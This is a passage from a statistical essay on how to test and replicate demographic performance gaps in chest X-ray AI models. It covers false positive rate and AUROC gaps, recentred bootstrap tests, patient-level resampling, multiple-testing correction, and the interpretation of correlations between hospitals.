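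The FPR test has an advantage because most findings are rare. The test set has 2,180 images of Hispanic patients. If 3.4% of them show pneumothorax, as in MIMIC-CXR overall, the AUROC for this group depends on about 74 images with the finding, while the FPR is calculated from about 2,100 without it. The contrast between 107 models and none is therefore partly due to sample size, but not entirely, since the median FPR gap in MIMIC-CXR was three times what chance would produce and the median AUROC gap only 1.3 times.

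Lotfinia and colleagues also checked what their test could detect by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test found a difference in 25% of cases when the noise created a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and in 64% when the gap was 0.078. These figures are for both hospitals together, without the correction, so a gap within one hospital would have been harder to detect.

At least one model has a race gap in ranking that this test could have missed. When Glocker and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the frozen foundation model and tested it on resampled CheXpert images, the AUROC for effusion was 0.81 for Black, 0.84 for white and 0.85 for Asian patients. Sensitivity was 62% for Black patients and 73% for white patients, and FPR was 17% and 21%, respectively. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a lower threshold could raise sensitivity for Black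 patients to 73%, but it would also raise their FPR to about 26%. Gupta and colleagues also observed AUROC differences by race with RAD-DINO, one of the encoders in the study of 117 models, but did not test whether chance could explain them.

Frozen encoders are a smaller concern. Glocker and colleagues expect frozen features to pass on an encoder's biases more readily than retrained ones, so results from them may not apply to fully trained networks. But the single models that showed the same pattern on No Finding were fully trained. Two of the nine public encoders had been trained on many of the test images, but when those encoders were left out, the FPR gap stayed significant in 89 of the remaining 91 models. The more serious limitation is that all 416 models used the same patients from two American hospitals, so the large number of models does not extend the study's evidence on race beyond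 those hospitals.

### Nine published studies

Lotfinia and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 22 published studies of medical imaging models, nine of which gave enough figures to test whether the gaps between groups exceeded chance. Only one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, and none was under a more cautious estimate of uncertainty. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or FPR, 36 were significant. In the 2021 underdiagnosis study, for example, the FPR on No Finding differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by race and sex. Chance would produce a gap of 1.7 points, or 3.6 after allowing for repeated images of the same patient.

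These counts are limited evidence. Twenty of the 34 AUROC gaps come from versions of one model for abdominal scans, tested on the same patients, and only eight concern chest X-rays. In simulations where one group's true AUROC was 0.10 lower, the cautious test typically detected the difference only 37% of the time. The only significant AUROC gap was 0.014, between women and men on No Finding in MIMIC-CXR, with at least 17,743 images of each. Small ranking gaps can therefore exist, but detecting them requires very large groups.

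The evidence on error rates is stronger for chest X-rays, where 16 of 21 gaps remained significant after allowing for repeated images. However, 12 of the gaps come from one study by Lotter, so the 21 are not all independent evidence.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If a gap comes entirely from a shift in scores, a separate threshold for each group can remove it without retraining. In the example, setting group B's threshold to 0.96 at the first hospital gives it the same FPR and sensitivity as group A. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals look at the threshold before they retrain a model, which is sensible because race-balanced training left the FPR gap unchanged. But they did not test this remedy, and Zhang and colleagues left it to future work. Lotter used a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which narrowed one model's race gap in sensitivity from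 7.7 to 4.2 points.

A hospital can also choose a better shared threshold. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 rare findings in MIMIC-CXR. They kept the model's scores and chose, for each finding, the threshold with the highest sensitivity in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of the positive calls were correct. The share of rare findings missed fell from 86.6% to 74.1% overall, and from 94.5% to 88.0% in the worst-served racial group. Because that group improved less than average, its gap from the average grew from 7.9 to 13.9 percentage points. Positive calls for these findings tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images. Most cases were still missed, which suggests that much of the problem with rare findings lies in how the model ranks the images.

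Even when group-specific thresholds equalise error rates, they can treat patients with the same risk differently. If a model is well calibrated, a shared threshold of 30% means that every patient with at least a 30% chance of disease gets a positive call. With thresholds of 30% for one group and 40% for another, a patient with a 35% chance of disease would get a positive call or not depending on their group. Zhang and colleagues point out that an imperfect model generally cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates when disease is more common in one group. Which a hospital should prefer depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. If a threshold difference means that many more sick patients in one group go home untreated, there is a good case for adjusting the thresholds.

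To set a threshold for each group, the hospital also has to know each patient's group and be allowed to use it, and Glocker and colleagues note that ethical and regulatory limits may apply. The hospital needs enough sick patients in every group. If a threshold is set for 80% sensitivity on 50 sick patients, that sensitivity has a standard error of almost six percentage points, as large as many of the gaps the threshold is meant to fix. If the labels are wrong more often in one group, equalising the measured error rates could make the true error rates less equal.

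Group-specific thresholds may not transfer between hospitals either. Suppose the developer deploys the example model at the second hospital, where group B's scores are lower than group A's, and keeps the thresholds of 0.66 for group A and 0.96 for group B. Sensitivity stays at 0.80 in group A but falls to 0.59 in group B. With the original shared threshold, group B's sensitivity would have been 0.71, so the separate thresholds more than double the gap, from 9 points to 20.

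## What a p-value for a subgroup gap shows

The finding that racial groups differ in error rates but not in ranking rests on p-values, as do many other results in this debate. A p-value is calculated by assuming a null hypothesis. For a subgroup gap, the null hypothesis is that the model, with its threshold fixed, would have the same FPR (or sensitivity, or AUROC) in every group if it were run on unlimited images from patients like those in the test set. The p-value is the probability that, if the null hypothesis were true, a test set of this size would show a gap at least as large as the observed one, purely because of which patients were in it. Researchers usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05.

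The p-value does not give the probability that the groups are equal or the size of the gap. Suppose a model's FPR is 20% in one group and 23% in another. With 200 sick patients in each group, p is about 0.46. It falls to 0.02 with 2,000 and to 3 × 10⁻¹³ with 20,000, for the same three-point gap.

A small p-value also does not show what caused the gap. In the earlier example of a perfect model, faulty labels caused the entire FPR gap, yet the gap's p-value is below 10⁻¹³.

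We also can't learn much about other hospitals from a p-value. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling test patients, without refitting the classifier or the threshold. Their p-values therefore reflect how the results might vary with a different sample of patients from the same source, but not with a new hospital or a newly trained model.

### Why equal groups show a gap

Suppose a model has a true FPR of 20% in each of four racial groups, and the test set has 300 sick patients from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the highest rate will exceed the lowest by 4.8 points on average, compared with 2.6 points if there were only two groups. The average gap is above zero even though the true rates are equal, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative.

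Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in six summaries of group differences, including the largest-minus-smallest gap and the variance between groups. For the variance, they derived its exact size. With $K$ groups, true rates $\mu_k$, measured rates $Y_k$ and standard errors $\sigma_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

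In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had the same true rate of 80%. The squared standard error of each group's observed rate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so sampling error alone makes the observed rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not solve the problem. Researchers often calculate them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws people from the sample with replacement and records how much the result varies. But the sample already contains noise, and redrawing from it adds about as much again. In the simulation, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 runs. Subtracting only the original noise from each draw did not help, but when Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value.

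Lotfinia and colleagues handle the bias with a recentred test. They calculate the observed gap $\hat\Delta$ from the group values $\hat m_j$, then resample the patients $B$ = 1,000 times. In each resample $b$, they subtract each group's original value from its new value $m^*_{jb}$, which leaves only the noise, and take the largest minus the smallest of these changes:

$$\hat\Delta = \max_j \hat m_j - \min_j \hat m_j, \qquad \Delta_b^\circ = \max_j (m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j) - \min_j (m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j)$$

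$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \Delta_b^\circ \geq \hat\Delta\}}{1 + B}$$

Suppose three groups have FPRs of 18%, 21% and 25%, a gap of seven points. In one resample the rates are 19%, 20% and 27%. The changes from the original rates are +1, −1 and +2 points, so the recentred gap is three points. If 30 of the 1,000 resamples give a recentred gap of at least seven points, p is 31 / 1,001, or 0.031. The average recentred gap across the resamples is the gap expected by chance.

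An interval for a largest-minus-smallest gap will almost always exclude zero, even when the gap is due to chance, so the recentred test can reverse a conclusion based on the interval. When all hospitals were combined, one pneumothorax model had a race gap in AUROC of 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.112, but the recentred test gave a p-value of 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. The same model's FPR gap was significant, at 23.1 points compared with 2.6 expected by chance.

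Sutariya and Petersen's software toolbox, meval, compares each group with a fixed complementary group instead of picking out the extreme groups. It shuffles group membership many times, divides each resulting difference by its standard error, and counts how often a shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Dividing by the standard error keeps the test valid when the groups differ in size or variability. The choice of comparison group is less convincing when a group combines several attributes. For example, meval compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, which leaves out young men and older women. A significant difference could be due to age alone, sex alone or both.

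### Several images of one patient

A patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day, and a model that misreads one of these images will probably misread others. Twenty images of one patient therefore give less information about the model than single images of 20 patients. The MIMIC-CXR test set used by Lotfinia and colleagues has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four each. If every patient had four images and the model's errors on them had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.5}$ = 1.58 times the one calculated by treating all images as independent.

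To measure how often the tests gave false positives, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, giving all of a patient's images the same new label. Any gap between the groups was then due to chance, so about 5% of tests should have had a p-value below 0.05. They repeated this 100 times for 13 findings and two image encoders.

| Measure | p below 0.05, resampling patients | p below 0.05, counting images |
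|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images rather than patients produced false alarms in about half of the FPR tests. FPR is probably affected most because most images lack any given finding, so its calculation includes many images of the same patients. Patient-level resampling brought the false alarm rate for FPR close to 5%, although the rates for AUROC and sensitivity were still slightly too high.

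The change mattered less with the real groups. Of 1,404 gaps by race, sex, age and insurance, 1,036 were significant when Lotfinia and colleagues counted images and 911 when they resampled patients. Many of the gaps were large enough to be significant with either method.

A simpler solution is to keep one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did in MIMIC-CXR, which left 41,168 images after they also excluded side views. For each patient, they kept an image with the most disease labels, so their sample probably has a smaller share of healthy images than the hospital normally takes. Neither method is possible with VinDr-CXR, which has no patient identifiers. Lotfinia and colleagues had to treat each of its images as a separate patient, so their p-values for this dataset are too small if some patients appear more than once.

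### Many groups, labels and models

If none of 117 models had a real gap, about six would still show a significant one at a threshold of 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%. A study that tests many labels and patient groups and reports only the smallest p-values will therefore almost always report a significant gap, even if none is real.

Lotfinia and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which they use, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.05k/m$. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and that result and all those before it count as significant. Suppose a study has these ten p-values:

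| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

Six results have p-values below 0.05, but only the first four are significant after the correction. Only the first two would pass the stricter Holm–Bonferroni method, which the meval toolbox uses and which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. That method suits a hospital that would act on any single result. Controlling the false discovery rate is enough for a survey of many models, where a few false alarms do little harm.

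Reducing the number of tests also helps. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands form 40 combined groups. Comparing every pair would take 780 tests, but comparing each group with all other patients takes 40. No correction can account for tests that researchers ran and did not report, or for groups they chose after seeing the results.

Correction can also hide real gaps when p-values come from resampling, because $M$ resamples cannot give a p-value below $1/(M+1)$ (University of Helsinki, *Chapter 4 Resampling*). With 1,000 resamples, the minimum is about 0.001. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for 416 models together, so a single model would need a p-value below 0.05 / 416, or 0.00012, to be significant. Nine models would have to reach the minimum of 0.001 for any of them to be significant. Up to eight models could therefore have had the minimum p-value for a race gap in AUROC at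 one hospital, and the study would still have reported no gaps. This makes "0 of 117" less conclusive than it sounds, although the finding that such gaps are much rarer than FPR gaps still holds. With 10,000 resamples, a single model could have reached significance.

### Bootstrap draws treated as data

Yang and colleagues report p-values far below any that their data could support. Their 2024 comparison of rules for choosing a model covered only 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient attribute, yet they give P = 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for the advantage of choosing by least group information rather than by smallest home gap.

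They used a one-tailed rank-sum test, which sorts the values from both rules into one list and checks whether one rule's values tend to rank higher. The strongest possible result is that every value for one rule exceeds every value for the other. With 42 values for each, the probability of this by chance is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{84}{42}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-25}$$

An exact test on the 42 combinations cannot give a smaller p-value, so the test must have ranked more than 42 values per rule. The methods section does not specify which values, but it describes 1,000 bootstrap draws for estimating the uncertainty of each rule's average. Yang and colleagues probably tested these draws as if they were 1,000 separate observations.

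If so, the p-value depends mainly on the number of draws. With 1,000 draws per rule, a p-value of 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ requires one rule to beat the other in only about 76% of random pairs of draws. The table shows how the p-value would change with the number of draws if that percentage stayed the same.

| Bootstrap draws per rule | p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹³ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁹¹⁶ |

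The patients, hospitals and models are identical in all three rows. Yang and colleagues also report P = 1.95 × 10⁻¹² for a similar rule. If they calculated it the same way, that rule won in only about 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two rules were equally good.

The averages do not depend on this test, so the first rule's advantage across the 42 combinations stands, but how likely it is to hold elsewhere remains unknown. If the two sets of draws were independent and roughly normal, the first rule doing better in 76% of pairs would correspond to a one-sided p-value of about 0.24, which is weak evidence. But both rules were applied to the same 42 combinations, so a paired test could give a much smaller p-value. It would calculate the difference between the rules within each draw and count how often the advantage disappeared. This test would still overstate the evidence if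 it treated the 42 combinations as independent, because they reuse the same five external datasets.

The 2025 study of CheXzero by Yang, Liu and colleagues seems to have the same problem. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, they report P = 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the model having a wider gap between white men and Black women than radiologists did. An exact rank-sum test needs at least 345 values on each side to give a p-value that small. The test set has 666 images, and white men and Black women together make up only about 37% of CheXpert, so they would account for about 244 of them. The number used is smaller still, because only images that show the disease count towards the false negative rate. This study also used 1,000 bootstrap draws, which could produce the reported p-value if the model's gap was wider in about 90% of random pairs of draws.

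The model's gap was still wider than the radiologists' gap on these images, but if the proportions were the same, only about 17 of the images would be of Black women.

A related mistake is to run an ordinary test on a single bootstrap sample as if it were the original data. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2016) shows that this produces too many false positives. In a simple test of an average, resampling doubles the variance of the test statistic, so a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 17%. The paper distinguishes this from a proper bootstrap test, which checks where the null value falls in the distribution of estimates from many bootstrap samples.

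Similar mistakes are common elsewhere in medicine. In cross-validation, researchers divide a dataset into, say, ten parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The ten results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. In May 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues reported in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that 204 of 210 studies in leading journals had tested such results as if they were independent. In simulations, the invalid tests gave 19% false positives on average after one round of ten-part cross-validation, and the rate rose towards 100% with more rounds on the same data.

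### Significant at one hospital but not at another

Even with valid p-values, researchers can go wrong when they compare hospitals. Suppose the FPR gap between women and men is 0.06 at one hospital, with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.04 at another, with a standard error of 0.025. The first gap is significant (p = 0.003) and the second is not (p = 0.11). It would be easy to conclude that the gap failed to replicate. But the two gaps differ by only 0.02, and the standard error of that difference is

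$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.025^2} = 0.032$$

The p-value for the difference between the hospitals is about 0.53. The data are compatible with the same gap at both hospitals, and with one that is 0.08 larger at the first or 0.04 larger at the second. To claim that two hospitals differ, researchers have to test the difference itself, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

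Yang and colleagues ran the CheXpert model on MIMIC-CXR and describe its sex gap as not significant on CheXpert but significant on MIMIC-CXR. That difference in significance does not by itself show that the gap changed. The better evidence is that the FPR rose by 3.1 points more for women than for men. If the error rates were around 20%, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.65 points with independent images. Doubling it to allow for repeated images of the same patients gives 1.3 points. By this rough calculation, the change is more than twice its standard error, so the gap probably did differ between the two hospitals.

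Two significant results do not establish a replication either. The recentred test uses unsigned gaps, so it can give a tiny p-value at both hospitals even if the group that is worse off differs between them. Counting the significant models at each hospital would miss this difference.

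## What a correlation between datasets shows

A p-value applies to one gap at a time. To compare many gaps at once, researchers often calculate the correlation between two datasets. Pearson's correlation coefficient, written *r* or *R*, measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. In a comparison of hospitals, each point shows a gap or error rate at one hospital on the horizontal axis and at the other hospital on the vertical axis. The meaning of the correlation depends on what each point represents.

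| Each point is | What a high positive correlation means |
|---|---|
| A model | Models with larger gaps at one hospital also have larger gaps at the other |
| A disease label | Diseases with larger gaps at one hospital also have larger gaps at the other |
| A patient group | Groups with higher error rates at one hospital also have higher error rates at the other |
| A hospital | Hospitals where one model has a larger gap are also those where a second model does |

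Only a correlation across patient groups directly shows whether the same groups are worse off at both hospitals, but it is hard to test because there are few groups. Comparisons of MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert usually use the three racial groups the datasets share (Asian, Black and white), and with three points, *r* has to exceed 0.997 to be significant.

### Models as points

The best-known correlations in this debate come from Yang and colleagues, who compared the fairness gaps of their MIMIC-CXR models on MIMIC-CXR images with the same models' gaps on external images. They calculated a correlation for each of 16 combinations of a label and a patient attribute. For effusion and age, *R* was 0.98 (P = 3.0 × 10⁻³⁶). For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50 (P = 0.0044), so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on external images. Five of the 16 correlations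 were negative, three were positive but below 0.5, and eight were at least 0.5. Overall AUROC, by contrast, correlated highly between MIMIC-CXR and external images in all 16.

The P-values reveal how many models went into each correlation. A standard test converts *r* and the number of points *n* into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the probability of a *t* at least that far from zero. For *R* = −0.50, 31 models give P = 0.0042, close to the published value. For *R* = 0.98, the answer is about 50 models. The researchers had trained 216 models for each combination, so the points must be a selection or averages over several training runs. With 31 points, the 95% confidence interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.73 to −0.18.

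Even that interval is too narrow if the models are closely related. They all learned from the same Boston images, and many differ only in a training setting or a random start. If the 31 models amounted to ten independent ones, a correlation of −0.50 would have a p-value of 0.14.

The P-value also does not account for chance in which images were included. The pneumothorax comparison is between white men and Black women, and the Boston test set has 5,027 images of Black women. If pneumothorax is as common among them as in the whole dataset, about 171 of those images show it. The corresponding number in the CheXpert test split is about 76. A different 76 images could have produced a noticeably different correlation.

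The P-value also doesn't measure how many hospitals would show the same pattern. Training another thousand models in Boston would make it smaller without adding evidence about other hospitals. Because Yang and colleagues merged their external datasets, each correlation compares Boston with a single external set, and the eight correlations involving race compare it with Stanford alone. The effusion result also depends heavily on Stanford, because CheXpert supplies about 79% of the external images that show an effusion, based on the datasets' sizes and prevalences. An *R* of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that age gaps for effusion carry over from Boston to Stanford, where the same labeller produced the labels, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to Alicante or Hanoi.

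Merging can also distort the gaps. NIH supplies about 41% of the external images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients over 80 (leaving out SIIM-ACR, which has labels only for pneumothorax). An age gap in the merged data is therefore partly a difference between hospitals. The correlation would not reveal this, because the hospital difference would shift every model's gap in much the same way.

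### Models and patients

A correlation across models may not hold across patients. On MIMIC-CXR, Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representation revealed more about a patient's group also had larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations they report. This does not show that the models miss the patients whose age or race is easiest to read. Testing that would require an analysis in which each data point is a patient rather than a model.

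Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used each patient as a data point, but to study privacy. They measured how easily a simple classifier could predict each patient's sex, age or race from the output of a frozen image encoder, and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient's images had been in the training data. On CheXpert, the two measures were unrelated in all 72 comparisons.

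Askari and Golnari's method is also useful for studies of gaps. A non-significant correlation does not prove that there is no correlation, so they required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. They could meet that standard with 10,500 patients in each analysis. A study that treats each model as one data point would need nearly 390 models, even if the observed correlation were zero. With 31 models, the interval is more than 0.6 wide. A weak correlation across a few dozen models therefore cannot show that home gaps and external gaps are unrelated.

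Askari and Golnari also erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could read, and the age gaps in underdiagnosis on CheXpert shrank. This experiment supports a link between encoded information and age gaps better than a correlation across models does, because models that encode more about age may also differ from the others in many other ways.

### Opposite trends in pooled images

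The high correlations for overall AUROC fit a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* across many models and kinds of change in the data: models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. The same may not hold for each group of patients.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correlation across a whole dataset may not hold for most of its images. The researchers trained 1,800 models on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR to tell images with a finding from images without one, then tested them on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR. Across models, home and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for MIMIC-CXR images on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found a subset of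 55,000 where it was −0.60. On these images, models that were more accurate at home tended to be less accurate. The overall correlation was still positive because the remaining images had a strong positive trend.

A search for a negative correlation can find one by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and checked the result on others. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. However, no hospital would see only the 55,000 selected images. More practically, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum. If these conditions are more common in some patient groups, a model that performs better overall could widen the gap between groups.

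Faulty labels are another possible cause of negative correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer, can reverse the usual trend. Label errors are common in MIMIC-CXR, but they are probably not the main reason for Salaudeen and colleagues' result. On the images that models most often got wrong, where label errors should be concentrated, the correlation was near zero rather than negative.

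### Disease labels as points

*CheXclusion* reports correlations within each dataset, not between datasets, and each point is a disease label. For every label, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the share of images with that label that came from a given patient group, and compared it with the group's sensitivity gap for that label. They wanted to know whether models detect a disease less well in groups that contribute few examples of it. Each correlation had up to 14 points, or eight in the combined dataset.

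They ran 33 such tests and lowered the significance threshold to 0.05 / 33, or 0.0015, to allow for the number. Most correlations were positive, and six were significant:

| Dataset | Patient group | *r* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Age 20–40 | 0.766 | 0.0013 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age 60–80 | 0.787 | 0.0008 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age over 80 | 0.858 | below 0.0001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race "Other" | 0.782 | 0.0009 |
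| CheXpert | Age 60–80 | 0.853 | 0.0001 |
| Combined | Age 60–80 | 0.936 | 0.0006 |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that gaps are seldom significantly correlated with a group's share of the cases. They also note that women make up 45% of the cases of each of three conditions in the NIH dataset (consolidation, nodules and pneumothorax), but the sex gap differs widely between them. Share alone therefore cannot determine the gap, though some of the variation between conditions is probably noise.

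The other 27 tests are weak evidence that share does not matter. With a threshold of 0.0015, *r* has to exceed about 0.76 to be significant with 14 labels, and about 0.91 with eight. A test on 14 labels would detect even a true correlation of 0.6 only about 15% of the time. The correlation for patients aged 60 to 80 is more interesting because it was significant in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Models at both hospitals detected a disease relatively well in this age group when the group accounted for many of the disease's cases, as they would if they used age as a clue to disease.

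Researchers can test whether gaps replicate by plotting each label's gap at one hospital against its gap at another. They should keep the signs, since unsigned gaps can correlate merely because some findings are easy to recognise at every hospital. When a model finds nearly every case in every group, there is little room for a gap in either direction. In *CheXclusion*, support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers) had the smallest age gap in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and were also among the labels that the models recognised best, with AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.898 respectively.

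### Perfect correlation with opposite gaps

Suppose five models underdiagnose women more than men by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points at one hospital, and their gaps at a second hospital are −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2 points. The correlation is 1 because every gap is eight points lower at the second hospital. But three of the models underdiagnose men more often there, one has no gap, and only one still underdiagnoses women more often. Adding the same number to every gap at one hospital doesn't change the correlation, and neither does multiplying them all by ten.

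A disparity can also replicate closely when the correlation is zero. Suppose the gaps of five other models are 5.0, 5.2, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.9 points at the first hospital and 4.9, 5.1, 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8 at the second. Every model disadvantages women by about five points at both hospitals, but the correlation between the two sets of gaps is zero.

### Noise and a narrow range of models

Correlations are also sensitive to sampling noise. If the true gaps vary between points with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each measured gap has a standard error of $s$, both the same at the two hospitals, the measured correlation is on average about

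$$r_{\text{measured}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

The table shows the result when the true gaps agree perfectly and the standard error is three points. A gap in the false negative rate has that standard error if the model misses 30% of cases and each group has about 470 independent cases.

| Standard deviation of the true gaps | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
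| 1 point | 0.10 |
| 3 points | 0.50 |
| 6 points | 0.80 |
| 12 points | 0.94 |

A study that compares only models with similar gaps will find a low correlation even if every gap transfers perfectly. This may be one reason why the highest correlation Yang and colleagues describe was for age. Some of their training methods closed large age gaps, so their models probably had a wide range of age gaps.

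Noise may also explain part of the contrast between gaps and overall performance. A better model usually makes fewer errors in both groups. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes this shared improvement but combines the noise in both rates. In a hypothetical set of models, the true overall error rate has a standard deviation of 5 points and the true gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two groups are equally large and each group's measured rate has an independent standard error of 1 point, the measured correlation between hospitals would be 0.98 for the overall error rate and 0.53 for the gap, even though the true values of both transfer perfectly.

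These calculations apply to noise that differs from point to point. When every model reads the same test images, an unrepresentative sample of women may increase all the gaps together. The correlation can stay close to 1 even if every measured gap is wrong by several points. Neither kind of noise can explain a true negative correlation, since noise pulls the measured value towards zero but not past it.

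### Hospitals as points

If each point were a hospital, the correlation would describe hospitals, but there are too few of them to estimate it precisely. SIIM-ACR reuses NIH images, so the six public datasets provide at most five points. With five points, *r* has to exceed 0.88 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Even a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to 0.98. For race there are only two hospitals, and the correlation would be uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line.

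With so few datasets, listing the direction of the gap in each one is more informative than a correlation. Rafferty and Rajan report that their models had the lowest F1 score for patients under 40 in all three datasets with age data: 0.436 in CheXpert, 0.622 at NIH and 0.339 in PadChest. If each of their three age groups were equally likely to come last, the same group would come last in every dataset one time in nine. The agreement may also come from the use of F1, which tends to be lower when a disease is rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and false positive rate are unchanged. Young patients have less disease at most hospitals. By AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence in this way, the oldest group did worst at NIH.

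### Choosing models and measuring agreement

A correlation across models helps developers choose between them. If home and external gaps are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the model with the smaller gap at home also has the smaller gap elsewhere is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. At *r* = 0.98, this is 94%, so a developer who wants a small age gap for effusion should pick the model with the smallest gap at home. At *r* = 0.5, the chance is 67%. At *r* = −0.50, it is 33%, which is worse than choosing at random.

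The correlation alone does not give the size of the gap in the new dataset. Baek, Jiang and colleagues note in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data helps in selecting a model, but that estimating the model's accuracy in a new setting takes labelled images from that setting. The same applies to gaps because the line relating gaps in the two datasets could have any slope or height. A hospital with enough labelled images to find that line could directly measure the gap of the model it plans to use.

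For replication, measures of agreement are more suitable. The concordance correlation coefficient is a modified correlation that falls when the two sets of values differ in average or spread:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average gaps at the two hospitals, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance. Alternatively, the Bland–Altman method takes the difference between the hospitals for each point and reports the average difference, with limits that should contain about 95% of the differences. The table shows both for the two sets of five models.

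| Measure | Gaps of 2 to 10 and −6 to 2 | All gaps near 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average difference (95% limits) | 8.0 points (8.0 to 8.0) | 0.0 points (−0.4 to 0.4) |
| Gaps in the same direction | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The concordance correlation detects the shift in the first set but fails on the second, because it also works only when the gaps vary. The intraclass correlation, which extends the idea to more than two hospitals, has the same weakness. The average signed difference and the count of directions give the right answer in both cases. They are also easier to interpret, since a difference of eight points means the same thing however similar the models in the study are.

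## How to test whether a subgroup finding replicates

The three views lead to different predictions, so comparing hospitals can help decide between them. If the disparities are systematic, a gap should have the same direction at hospitals whose data have different flaws, and remain when radiologists relabel the images. If flaws in the datasets produce the gap, it should shrink once researchers correct the labels or compare patients of the same age in the same X-ray view. If the gap is specific to one model at one hospital, its size and perhaps its direction should vary even between datasets with good labels and similar patients.

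In a hypothetical study, a team suspects that No Finding classifiers mislabel sick women as healthy more often than sick men. To check whether this disparity replicates, the team plans to train and test models by the same procedure at three hospitals, called North, East and West.

### State the claim before looking at the data

Before it calculates anything, the team writes down the groups (women and men), the label (No Finding), the measure (FPR), the direction (higher in women) and the smallest gap that would matter (two percentage points). If it left the direction open, a gap against women at North and a gap against men at West could both pass as confirmation. If it left the label or measure open, it could almost always find something that seems to replicate.

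The smallest gap that matters is a judgement, not a statistical result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking how large a result must be to change clinical practice. A two-point gap means the program misses 20 more patients among 1,000 sick women than among 1,000 sick men. Another team might choose one point or five, which is acceptable if it gives its reasons and chooses before seeing the results.

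### Choose datasets with different flaws and match the rest

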